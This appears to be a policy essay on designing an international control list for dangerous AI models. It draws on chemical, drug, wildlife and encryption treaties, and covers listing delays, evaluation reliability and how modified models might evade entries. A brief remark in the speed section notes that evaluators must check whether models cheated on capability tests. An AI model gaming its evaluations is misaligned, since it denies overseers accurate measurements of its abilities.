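Recusal, or keeping a member out of a particular decision, works best when each decision affects only a few companies. A listing for a dangerous AI capability could affect every leading developer, and few specialists might remain if all those companies' employees, shareholders and grant holders were recused. Recusal can also be hard to enforce when colleagues must vote on it. On a 20-member panel under Montreal's rule, 15 of the other 19 members would have to agree to exclude someone against that person's will, so five could prevent it.

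Governments could instead require developers to submit their data, including the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, before the committee starts its review. Companies would then no longer benefit from staying silent, as they do under the Stockholm procedure. Complying should also be easier than tracing a chemical through thousands of car parts, because a developer knows which model it trained and which tests it ran. But the developer would still choose and run the tests, and a duty to hand over bad results gives it a reason not to look for them. The countries where the companies are based would also have to enforce the duty, and their governments may want those companies to stay ahead.

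Government testing institutes could provide evidence that doesn't come from the developer. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests advanced models, though it has largely relied on companies to grant access voluntarily. Few countries have the staff and computing power to do this, and China may not trust an American institute's findings about a Chinese model, and vice versa. The OPCW deals with a similar problem by sending samples to independent laboratories. Institutes in different countries could likewise repeat each other's tests, but a full examination might require the model's parameters. A company would be far less willing to share those than a factory would be to give up a chemical sample.

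An AI committee could combine these safeguards with the Montreal panel's original division of work. Company engineers would sit on technical groups and explain what the tests measure, while a smaller panel without current employees of AI developers would write the final advice. This smaller panel would work mainly from compulsory submissions and tests that institutes in at least two countries had repeated. Its members would need to know enough to challenge the engineers, and people with that knowledge are the ones AI companies most want to hire. Barring members from such jobs for a year or two after they leave would protect the panel's independence but make good candidates harder to find.

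## How long does listing take, and how does that compare with the pace of AI?

Under the Stockholm Convention, even a chemical that meets little resistance takes nearly five years to go from a government's proposal to a binding listing. If present trends hold, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter will grow about a hundredfold in five years.

Delays can occur at three stages of a listing. Evidence builds up before any government proposes the item, experts and governments then review the proposal and reach a decision, and the decision takes time to become binding. Treaty records date the second and third stages fairly exactly, but the first has no official start, so any estimate of its length depends on what counts as evidence.

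### From proposal to binding force

| Item | Count starts | Decision | Time to decision | Binding from | Further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins (SCCPs) | 2006 | May 2017 | Nearly 11 years | 18 December 2018 | 19 months |
| Endosulfan | 2007 | April 2011 | Nearly 4 years | 27 October 2012 | 18 months |
| Pentachlorophenol | 2011 | May 2015 | About 4 years | 15 December 2016 | 19 months |
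| Decabromodiphenyl ether | 2013 | May 2017 | About 4 years | 18 December 2018 | 19 months |
| UV-328 | 2020 | May 2023 | About 3 years | 26 February 2025 | 21 months |
| Novichoks (joint proposal) | 16 October 2018 | 27 November 2019 | 13 months | 7 June 2020 | 6 months |
| Mephedrone, a stimulant | June 2014 | March 2015 | 9 months | 180 days after notice | At least 6 months |
| Isotonitazene, an opioid | October 2020 | April 2021 | 6 months | Receipt of notice | Only the time the notice takes |

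The first five items are Stockholm chemicals. Their count runs from the year a government submitted the proposal to the COP's decision. Their binding date is the one for members that neither opted out nor chose the opt-in rule. The Novichok count starts with the formal proposal. The count for the two drugs starts when the World Health Organization's expert committee met to review them, which makes the drug treaties look slightly faster than they were because preparation began earlier.

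The listing of UV-328, a plastic additive, went about as fast as the Stockholm procedure allows. UV-328 passed the three rounds of review at three consecutive committee meetings, and the COP listed it at the next opportunity. That took three years, and the listing took almost two more to become binding, so a Stockholm listing can take nearly five years even when nobody obstructs it.

Most of that time is due to the meeting schedule. The committee meets once a year and the COP every two years, so the effect of a delay depends on when it happens. Doubts about chlorpyrifos held up its risk profile for a year, but they probably didn't delay the listing. Without them the committee would have finished in October 2023, after that year's COP, and governments would still have had to wait until 2025. For the brominated dioxins, however, a one-year deferral set back the earliest possible listing by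 two years.

Disputes over evidence delayed the slowest listing, that of SCCPs, which industry uses in metalworking fluids and plastics. The European Union (2017) recorded that it had nominated them in 2006. The committee acted quickly at first. Its decision of 6 November 2006, which the law database Ecolex lists as the Stockholm Convention's *Décision POPRC-2/8* (2006), led to a request for the convention's members and observers to submit information by 2 February 2007. But the decision text on InforMEA shows that the risk profile the COP considered came from the committee's eleventh meeting, in 2015, and the risk management evaluation from its twelfth. The committee therefore spent about nine years deciding whether SCCPs were harmful enough to justify global action, and one year deciding what to do about them.

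The last interval varies much less, because the treaty fixes most of it. Members have a year to opt out, but the year begins only with the UN's official notice, which has come six to nine months after the COP's decision. The Rotterdam Convention's members also listed SCCPs, at a meeting held alongside the Stockholm one in spring 2017. The Rotterdam listing came into force for every member on 15 September 2017, according to InforMEA. The Stockholm listing, which had to wait for the opt-out period to end, followed fifteen months later.

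The chemical weapons procedure was faster even though both sides objected. It sets a deadline for each official step, and the Executive Council meets several times a year, so a proposal doesn't have to wait for an annual meeting of experts. An AI treaty could copy the deadlines and the frequent meetings without lowering its standard of evidence.

### Waiting for somebody to propose it

The interval before nomination is often the longest. The UK government's 2021 proposal to list medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs) cites European assessments from 2005 and 2007. At least 14 years therefore passed between the second assessment and the nomination, compared with four between the nomination and the COP's decision. Regulators were already studying MCCPs when the early assessments were made, though those assessments didn't prove that the chemicals met the treaty's criteria, and no treaty rule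 obliged anyone to nominate them. Governments also had little time left at the conference itself. UNEP's *Draft decision SC-12/[--]* (2025), the text on which they were to decide, is dated 6 May, three days before the meeting closed, and the next COP was two years away.

Listing lagged by years in both the drug and weapons cases. Britain banned mephedrone in April 2010, nearly five years before the UN vote. The proposal to list the Novichoks came ten years after their supposed structures were published.

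Wildlife offers the only large sample. IUCN keeps a Red List that assesses species' risk of extinction and the causes of it. In *Long delays in banning trade in threatened species* (2019), the economist Eyal Frank and the ecologist David Wilcove took 958 species that the Red List names as endangered by international trade, and compared the date on which it first did so with the date on which CITES protected each one. Princeton University's *Delays in Banning Wildlife Trade Put Hundreds of Species at Risk* (2019) sets out the results:

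- 28% of the species had no CITES protection.
- 62% had either waited for protection, for as long as 19 years, or were still waiting, up to 24 years after the Red List first named them.
- 36% were on a CITES appendix before the Red List named them.

The pattern was the same for the most threatened species, so governments did not seem to be dealing with the urgent cases first.

The longest waits were 19 and 24 years, and the summary gives no typical wait, so readers can easily take too much from the 62%. According to Princeton's own headline material, two-thirds of the species wait "close to or more than two decades". Frank says more cautiously that CITES lags "considerably" behind the Red List in nearly two-thirds of cases. The 36% also suggests a weakness in the method. Either CITES had information that IUCN lacked, or IUCN was short of staff and assessed those species late. In both cases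 the Red List date is a poor substitute for the date of first evidence, and some real waits were longer than the study could measure.

A later study, *Identifying species likely threatened by international trade on the IUCN Red List* by Challender, Cremona and colleagues, measured the size of the backlog but not how long species had waited. It developed the first systematic method for identifying species likely threatened by trade and found 2,211, of which CITES covered 1,307, or 59%. Of the roughly 900 left out, 370 are Endangered or Critically Endangered, according to the University of Oxford (2023), and gaps in the data mean the true number could be much higher. The uncovered share is larger than in the 2019 study, but this doesn't show that CITES has fallen further behind, because the two studies chose their species differently. The giraffe's case also suggests that a listing wouldn't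 necessarily help all 900.

Frank and Wilcove want any CITES member to propose a species promptly once the Red List names it. An equivalent rule for AI would automatically open a review when a test produced a certain result. Somebody would still have to run the test, but the rule would remove the wait for a government to make a nomination, which in several of these cases was longer than the formal procedure.

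### How fast AI is moving

METR, a research group that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then has each model attempt the same tasks several times. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half, so a model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds in about half its attempts at tasks that take an expert two hours. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than an expert would.

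The horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who studies AI progress at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about twelve, and by early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. She had to revise her expectations in less than two months, while a Stockholm risk profile has to stay valid for about two years until governments vote on it.

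These figures are uncertain, especially for the best models. The 95% confidence interval on the twelve-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the test tasks are long enough to challenge such a model. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

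Two outside reanalyses help show which parts of METR's results are reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons of individual models were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

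A review committee could be fairly sure that models were improving quickly but unsure whether a particular model had crossed a treaty's threshold. If a treaty listed every model with a time horizon above ten hours, a developer whose model scored twelve could make a credible statistical case that the true figure was six.

AI developers also release new models more often than committees meet. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR published horizons for five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. By May, it had yet to measure a sixth, GPT-5.5, and new models from Anthropic and xAI. One evaluation involves about a thousand runs and takes at least a week or two, since people have to check whether the model cheated. If a committee screened a named model at one annual meeting, the model's developer would probably have replaced it several times by the next.

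Hardware growth gives a steadier measure. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means it doubles about every nine months (Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, October 2026). Over a five-year listing:

60 months ÷ 9 months ≈ 6.7 doublings

2^6.7 ≈ 100

Compounding the annual rate of 2.5 over five years gives nearly the same answer, about 98. Even over the 600 days of the Novichok amendment, growth would be about four and a half times.

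The hundredfold figure assumes that a trend observed for less than three years will continue for five, and it may not. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they aren't statistically significant. The figure also counts all the chips sold, which many companies share and use for many purposes, so the largest training run won't necessarily grow a hundredfold. However, the figure understates growth in the capacity to run AI agents, because newer chips are better suited to that work. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times. Even if growth slowed to half its present pace, doubling every 18 months, computing power would increase tenfold in five years.

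Delay does less harm with chemicals than with AI. SCCPs were the same substances in 2018 as in 2006, so the committee's early evidence still applied when the listing took effect. The main harm from listing a chemical slowly is extra years of pollution. Evidence about AI goes out of date, because a new generation of models arrives before a review ends. A late listing is also harder to make up for when developers have published a model's parameters, because listing the model doesn't remove the existing copies.

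### Fast tracks in existing law

Drug regulators have faced a milder version of this problem for decades, because chemists can change a molecule faster than officials can review it. Regulators usually respond by controlling the substance first and finishing the review afterwards.

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs allows provisional international controls on a substance while it is under review. When a government or WHO notifies the UN that a new substance may need control, Article 3 requires members to consider controlling it provisionally. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, the UN body that votes on listings, can also order all members to apply the treaty's Schedule I controls. The order has no fixed time limit and lasts until the Commission decides on WHO's recommendation. The 1971 convention on psychotropic substances also calls for each member to consider provisional control,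 but it doesn't let the Commission impose it.

National powers are quicker and have firmer limits. In the United States, the Attorney General can place a drug in Schedule I temporarily to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", after 30 days' notice. Officials must consider three factors, mainly about abuse and public health, instead of the usual eight. The order lasts two years and can be extended by one. The United States used this power on isotonitazene in August 2020, eight months before the UN vote. Britain's temporary orders last 12 months and require advice from its expert council on drugs. The first, in April 2012, covered methoxetamine, a drug similar to ketamine. Permanent control followed in February 2013, before the order expired.

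The American controls on fentanyl-related substances went less smoothly. The Drug Enforcement Administration listed them temporarily as a group in February 2018. Two years later there was still no permanent rule, and Congress extended the order repeatedly before making the control permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after the original listing. Supporters could say that the temporary order kept dangerous drugs under control while lawmakers argued. But Congress kept postponing the deadline that was supposed to force a proper review, which is what critics of emergency powers fear.

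An expiry date is still the best part of these schemes, because it changes who gains from delay. A chemical stays on sale while the Stockholm committee deliberates, so delay suits its makers. Under a temporary listing, the restriction already applies, so a company that wants it lifted has a strong reason to supply evidence quickly. The regulator then has less reason to hurry, which is why the order has to lapse automatically unless the review confirms it.

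Copying this for AI would be harder than the drug cases suggest. Few people lose money when a government temporarily bans a new street drug, but a temporary restriction on a leading AI model could disrupt thousands of businesses. A mistaken restriction would do real damage before the review could correct it. Governments would be more willing to accept such a power over models that developers haven't yet released, because waiting does less harm and copies haven't spread. They would also need someone to use the power between conferences. A later section discusses a draft AI agreement with a 30-day power.

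Even two years is a long time for AI, because at the current pace the quarterly supply of computing power grows more than sixfold in that period. A temporary AI listing would probably need to last only months and be reviewed by a body that meets continuously.

### Would broad entries make speed less important?

If an entry covers a whole family of present and future items, governments don't have to rush to list each new one. The best evidence for this is the CWC's general-purpose criterion, which kept Novichoks illegal as weapons throughout the years when nobody changed the schedules.

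Broad entries, however, help only with variations that their drafters foresaw. The new Novichok entries were broad, but they did not cover the agent used on Alexei Navalny. Broad entries can also take longer to agree on, because governments have to satisfy themselves about items that nobody has studied. This was part of the difficulty with the brominated dioxins.

For AI, a broad entry would move much of the delay from listing to testing. Suppose a treaty restricted any model able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack unaided. Governments wouldn't have to list each model separately, and the entry would still apply if a developer changed a model's name or training method. But someone would have to test every new model against the description, and the METR figures suggest that the tests are least reliable for the most capable models. A week or two of testing is far better than five years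 of listing if the result is clear. If it isn't, the argument that delayed the listing of SCCPs for nine years could recur for each model, with less time to settle it.

Broad entries reduce how often governments have to add to the list, but they don't make any one listing faster. Somebody would still need to recognise the danger, propose the entry, win a vote and wait for the decision to bind. Breadth is most useful for dangers that negotiators can already describe, because they could put those in the treaty's first list. The response to a danger that nobody had thought of would still depend on the speed of the procedure.

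## Should a list name single items or whole classes?

Underground chemists redesign drugs to escape control lists, and governments keep rewording the lists in response. Some laws name each drug, some describe a whole family of molecules, and others cover anything similar enough to a listed drug or anything with a certain effect. Family-wide entries seem to discourage new variants within the family, but producers can move to another family. Changing an AI model can be much cheaper than redesigning a drug, so an AI list would have a worse version of the same problem.

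### One substance at a time

Under both UN drug conventions, WHO's expert committee reviews each substance, and the 53 governments on the Commission on Narcotic Drugs then vote on its advice. Adding a substance requires a simple majority under the 1961 convention, which covers narcotics such as heroin, and a two-thirds majority under the 1971 convention, which covers psychotropic substances such as LSD. In March 2025 the Commission added one synthetic opioid by 50 votes to none, according to CND Blog's *Item 5 implementation of the international drug control treaties* (2025), an unofficial record.

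That December, a WHO official summarised the criteria for listing a substance, in remarks recorded in CND Blog's *Reconvened 68th Session CND* (2025). Under the 1961 convention, a substance qualifies if it is open to similar abuse and has similar ill effects to a listed drug, or if it can be converted into one. The criteria under the 1971 convention cover dependence, harmful effects on the nervous system and resemblance to listed substances. They also require evidence that abuse is, or is likely to become, a public health and social problem. Resemblance to a listed drug helps a substance qualify, but each substance still needs its own review and vote.

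By August 2026, countries had reported 1,525 new psychoactive substances to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026), up from 254 in 2013. The Commission had put 89 of them under control by December 2025 and added three more in March 2026, bringing the total to 92, or 6% of those reported.

The gap is less serious than it looks because a new substance lasts less than two years on average in a national drug market, and WHO concentrates on those that persist and do most harm. One of the three substances added in 2026 was a synthetic cannabinoid that laboratories had first reported in 2015, according to UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026). Eleven years is a long wait, but the drug was rarely detected before 2024. Nitazenes, a family of powerful synthetic opioids, better show the weakness of listing substances one at a time. Laboratories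 had found 34 of them by the end of 2025, and the Commission had controlled ten. Its March vote added two more, but more than 20 known variants remained outside the treaty and available to producers.

### Families, likeness and effect

National laws go further by using generic definitions. A generic definition describes a core molecule and a set of changes to it, and covers every substance those changes can produce. Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD) recommended one for nitazenes in 2022. The version in ACMD (2025) allows for eight kinds of change and limits the size of the molecule.

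The council has had to keep widening the generic control on nitazenes. ACMD (2023) records that one nitazene already found in Britain fell outside the proposed wording. In November 2024 the council added a group of variants as a precaution, because research suggested that one of them would be potent (ACMD, 2024). The generic control became law in January 2025. By October the council had learned of two more nitazenes that the wording did not cover.

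American law controls "fentanyl-related substances" in much the same way, an approach lawyers usually call class scheduling. The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of change. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances that fit this definition, but a substance that fits is illegal even if it isn't listed.

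The class of fentanyl-related substances contains thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what many of them do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), this appears to be why the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) could not make the control permanent by its usual route, which requires evidence. Critics call the definition too broad, because it may include inactive substances, and too narrow, because it leaves out dangerous opioids with a different structure.

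China uses both methods. Its 2025 catalogue names 396 substances and adds three whole classes: fentanyls, synthetic cannabinoids and nitazenes, according to LexisNexis' *Three Authorities Issue New Catalogs on Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances*.

An analogue law leaves courts to decide which substances it covers. The US Analogue Act of 1986 covers a substance if its structure is "substantially similar" to that of a listed drug and it either has a similar effect or the seller presents it as having one. Prosecutors must prove this in each case, along with the seller's intent that people consume the substance.

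Stephen McFadden, who supplied stimulant powders known as "bath salts" to a video store in Virginia, seems to have studied the law. He often labelled his products "not for human consumption", or stated that they contained no analogues of certain listed drugs. In McFadden v. United States (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must show that a seller knew the substance was controlled, or knew which substance it was. The Court did not accept that the Act was too vague without a stricter test, partly because a knowledge requirement already protects people who had no warning. Chief Justice John Roberts doubted that knowing a drug's identity should be enough. He asked readers which of two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, was a controlled substance. (It is hydrocodone.)

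NACDL, an association of defence lawyers, says in its brief for *McFadden v. United States* (2015) that courts also disagree about what makes two molecules similar. The association has an interest in saying so, but the DEA has also complained that analogue cases may control a drug less effectively than listing it specifically.

Some governments define controlled drugs by their effect rather than their chemistry. Singapore has controlled new substances since 2024 by their capacity to produce a psychoactive effect, its delegate said in CND Blog's *Plenary Wednesday morning session* (2026). Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act of 2016 takes a similar approach and covers drugs that ministers have not yet listed. British officials still list the worst ones, because listing brings heavier penalties. The Chemical Weapons Convention also combines a general ban with a list that triggers extra duties.

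### Where the producers went

If class entries work, producers should stop making new variants within the class. American data fit that prediction. The US Government Accountability Office's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) found that police and customs officers came across fewer fentanyl variants not individually listed after the US class control began in 2018. GAO did not establish the cause, and China, a main source of the drugs, introduced its own class control in 2019.

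Producers seem to have moved to other opioid families instead. Nitazenes began appearing worldwide after China controlled fentanyls as a class. China controlled nitazenes as a class in July 2025, and they became less common late that year. A third family, the orphines, then spread. Colombo Plan's *Emerging Global Synthetic Opioid Threats* (2026) describes this as a recurring pattern.

In November and December 2024, laboratories in Latvia found the orphine cychlorphine in 10 of 181 used syringes. A year later they found it in 111 of 200, according to *Cychlorphine* (2026), a report by the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA). Four EU countries have confirmed 31 deaths of people exposed to the drug, most of whom had also taken other substances. Thirty of the deaths came after China's control took effect.

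However, the control can't have created the orphines. Swedish police seized cychlorphine in August 2024, eleven months before the control took effect, and UNODC (2025) reported that relatives of brorphine, an older orphine, were already prominent among the new opioids of 2024. Laboratories have also become better at detecting them. EUDA concludes only that the rise "may be linked in part" to China's decision, which seems about right, since the control probably sped up a move that had already started.

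Listing single substances also drives producers to substitutes, but to closer ones. Several countries controlled brorphine soon after it appeared, and about four years later its close relatives began to turn up. A class entry covers close relatives too, so a producer has to find a less familiar molecule. That takes more work, but the result can be worse for users. Some orphines are at least as potent as fentanyl, and neither fentanyl test strips nor routine hospital screening is likely to detect them. An AI developer who switched methods to escape a listing might also escape the tests that regulators had designed for the old method.

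Britain's response to the orphines shows how hard it is to define a class. In ACMD (2026), the council recommended two generic definitions, one for each of the family's core structures. It had looked at Germany's new definition, which covers variants that nobody has yet reported but leaves out a group that includes a very potent drug already on sale in Europe. The British wording had to cover that group without catching related molecules that doctors use as antipsychotics. The government accepted the advice in May 2026. Because Parliament can take months to approve such a change, ministers said they would first control seven named drugs with a temporary order (UK government, *Government response to the ACMD's seventh addendum on orphines*, 2026). Naming single items is a sensible stopgap while lawyers and chemists work on a definition of the class.

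### What a broad entry costs

Listing an untested substance makes it harder to find out whether it is harmless. In the United States, officials need evidence of medical use, or of no potential for abuse, before they can move a drug out of Schedule I, the strictest category. To collect that evidence, scientists have to work with the drug, and they need special permission to do so.

GAO found that the DEA had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study fentanyl-related substances after 2018. Researchers still complained about how long approval took, and the figure excludes anyone the paperwork deterred from applying. Congress made some concessions to researchers in the 2025 Act. Scientists already registered for Schedule I research can keep studying a substance after it is listed if they apply within 90 days. An AI treaty would need a similar rule so that safety researchers could keep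 testing listed models.

Civil rights groups also feared that people would go to prison over harmless substances. There were few cases in the first years to test this fear. In fiscal years 2019 and 2020, American courts sentenced three people for trafficking class-listed fentanyls, and other cases were pending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*.

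The Stockholm Convention also has class entries, several of which cover PFAS, a large group of very durable fluorinated chemicals. The entry for one of these, PFOA, covers the acid, its salts and "PFOA-related compounds", which broadly means anything that breaks down into PFOA. The review committee keeps "indicative lists" of chemicals that fit such entries.

In 2025 Xuezhi Xiao, the committee's Chinese member, asked whether these lists were part of the treaty. He pointed out that some chemicals were on the lists for two different entries, and warned that governments could break the rules unintentionally. The chair, Peter Dawson, replied that the duty comes from the definition and that the lists only help governments apply it, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports. The US fentanyl law works the same way. This approach guards against evasion, because a chemical that fits the definition is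 covered even if an official forgot to list it, but companies have to work out what is covered. John Mumbo of Kenya wanted the lists to include each chemical's uses, to help enforcement officers and industry. Andreas Buser, the Swiss member, said that would be impossible. A plastics trade association asked for standard laboratory methods, because companies still have trouble measuring the chemicals.

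CITES members, by contrast, use broad entries because inspectors can't always tell a protected species from its look-alikes, as with the eels. In 2016 members listed the whole rosewood genus, *Dalbergia*, because its species are hard to tell apart once they are sawn into planks. Rosewood is a traditional material for guitars and clarinets, so musicians and instrument makers then needed permits to take or send instruments abroad. In 2019 members exempted finished instruments.

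A narrow entry makes clear what is forbidden but is easy to evade. Broadening the entry covers more variants, but it also covers harmless items and makes it harder for people to know whether they are breaking the law.

| Wording | Who can tell what it covers | How to step around it | What it may catch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named item | Anyone who can identify the item | Make a small change | Very little |
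| A described family | A specialist | Make a change that the description omits, or use another family | Relatives that nobody has tested |
| Anything "substantially similar" | Often nobody, until a court decides | Dispute the similarity or the intended use | Whatever a court finds similar enough |
| Anything with a certain effect | Whoever has tested it | Hide or dispute the effect | Useful products with the same effect |

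### When is a changed model still the listed model?

A treaty that named an AI model would need to say what happens when somebody changes it. Developers can do this in several ways:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on a small set of examples.
- Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, for instance by averaging them.
- Compression removes some parameters or stores them less precisely, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.
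- Distillation trains a second, usually smaller, model to imitate the first.
- New tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code, extend what a model can do without altering its parameters.

Listing an AI model by its exact parameters would be useless, and listing it by name would be worse. A few minutes of fine-tuning changes the parameters. A file check could confirm that two copies are identical, but it couldn't show that a slightly altered copy came from the same source.

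The European Union has already had to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Its AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that developed it. In July 2025 the European Commission published a guideline on when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider too. The modification must use more than a third of the computation that went into training the original, as the Commission's *General FAQ* confirms.

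The one-third figure may be less strict than it sounds. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the amount of computation is only an indicator. But the Commission's FAQ presents the figure as the condition itself. A regulator worried about dangerous modifications that use little computation would prefer CMS's reading, under which they could still count.

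The threshold applies only to outsiders. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, a model that its original provider develops further always counts as the same model. This rule would be useful for a control list, because a developer couldn't escape a listing by issuing an update.

### Testing the one-third rule

Suppose a company has trained a model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. (The models and numbers here are invented.) Engineers usually estimate training compute, measured in arithmetic operations or FLOP, as six operations per parameter per token:

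6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A third of that is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A second company fine-tunes the model on 500 million tokens about computer break-ins, and the model becomes much better at them:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁸) = 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is one ten-thousandth of the threshold. The company would have to fine-tune on five trillion tokens to reach it.

A third company has the original model write a trillion tokens of text, and trains a new model with ten billion parameters on that text:

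6 × (1 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²² FLOP

The original model also used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to write the text, at roughly two operations per parameter per token. That is ten times as much as training the small model took. A recital of the AI Act counts producing synthetic data as part of training, so the better total is 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

| | Fine-tuned model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used | 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
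| Share of the original's training compute | 1/30,000 | About 1/41 |
| More than one-third? | No | No |
| More than the draft guideline's fixed figure? | No | Yes |

The last row refers to an earlier version of the rule. The Commission's draft set a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. In the final version, the threshold rises with the computation used to train the original model, so an outsider can use more computation to change a larger model without becoming a provider.

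The fine-tuned model would therefore still count as the original. If the original was on a control list, that would be the right result, because the altered copy would stay on the list. If the original was not listed, a copy fine-tuned to break into computers would stay off the list too, even though it was now dangerous.

The distilled model is harder to classify because it contains none of the original's parameters. It is arguably not a modification, in which case the one-third rule doesn't apply. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. On the full count the distilled model exceeds that threshold, so its maker would be the provider of a new model. If regulators counted only the distilled model's own training, it would fall below the threshold, and its maker might not have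 to meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. A list that named only the original would not cover the distilled model in either case, even if the distilled model had learned the skill that led governments to list the original.

Merging or compressing models can take almost no training, and adding tools takes none, so the result would nearly always count as the original model under the rule. That makes little sense when a listed model is merged with an unlisted one.

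The rule can still serve the Commission's purpose, which was to spare thousands of small companies that adapt existing models from the duties of a large developer. Even a modifier that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for its own changes. But the rule was designed to divide up paperwork, and it is a poor guide to whether a dangerous ability has survived a modification.

### Following the family tree

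A control list could instead cover a named model and everything derived from it, including models trained on its output. The Stockholm entry for PFOA is similar, but it covers related compounds because they break down into PFOA, whereas this list would cover models because of where they came from. It would include both the fine-tuned and distilled models, whatever they cost to make.

Such an entry would be too broad without some limits. AI-written text is all over the internet, so a developer could train on a listed model's output without knowing it. The entry could borrow the knowledge requirement from the McFadden case and apply only to developers who knew, or deliberately avoided finding out, where their training material came from. Some derivatives would also have lost the dangerous ability, particularly after heavy compression. Governments could presume that a derivative was covered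 until its developer showed in tests that the ability was gone. This would make whoever changed the model responsible for testing it, but the rule would be only as reliable as the tests.

Tracing ancestry also doesn't cover an unlisted model that somebody makes dangerous. The 1961 drug convention addresses a similar problem by covering substances that people can convert into a listed drug. WHO's experts applied this rule to the coca leaf in 2025. They found that chewing the leaf or drinking it as tea did not appear to cause serious public health problems, but that extracting cocaine from it was easy and needed no special expertise, so they advised keeping it in Schedule I. Colombia objected that the leaf itself does little harm.

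An AI treaty with a convertibility rule could cover an open-weight model that was safe as published but that anybody could easily fine-tune into a dangerous one. The rule would be hard to limit because nearly all open-weight models are easy to fine-tune. Governments would have to decide how much skill, data and computation a conversion could require before the original model no longer counted as convertible.

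## How does something come off a list?

Lawyers use "decontrol" to mean removing an item from a control list or loosening its entry. How hard it is depends on the voting rules and on who loses money while the control lasts. UN members kept cannabis in their strictest category of drugs for 59 years. The United States lifted most of its limits on exporting strong encryption about three years after it stopped treating the software as a weapon, and it removed its export control on AI models before anyone had enforced it.

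### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the twentieth century, its main users were armies, spies and diplomats, and American law treated it as a military technology. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes two export control lists. The State Department ran the Munitions List, which covered weapons and similar items, and the Commerce Department ran a list of dual-use items, which have both military and civilian uses. Most encryption was on the Munitions List, so a company selling a secure email program abroad could need the same kind of licence as a weapons exporter.

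Officials separated weak products from strong ones by the length of the key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker may have to try:

2^40 ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² keys

2^56 ≈ 7.2 × 10¹⁶ keys

A 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work to find as a 40-bit key. According to the German trade magazine Computerwoche, the arms rules barred exports with keys longer than 40 bits until 1996, although some buyers, such as banks, could get licences for longer ones.

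Keys within that limit soon proved easy to break. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student in California, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 machines. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a computer for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours and could have found a 40-bit key in seconds.

President Bill Clinton ordered commercial encryption moved to the dual-use list in November 1996, and the Commerce Department's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) implemented the order on 30 December. The government still wanted to be able to read messages, so it tied exports to key recovery, which lets officials obtain a user's key. FindLaw's *Piecing Together the Encryption Puzzle* describes the rules of that period, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export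 Controls* covers the later steps.

| Period | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| Before December 1996 | Mostly products with keys of up to 40 bits |
| From December 1996 | Up to 56 bits, if the company committed to key recovery within two years; longer keys only with key recovery already in place |
| From 1998 | 56-bit products generally; stronger ones to insurers, American companies' foreign subsidiaries and some others |
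| From January 2000 | Any key length to most users outside "terrorist countries", after a technical review |

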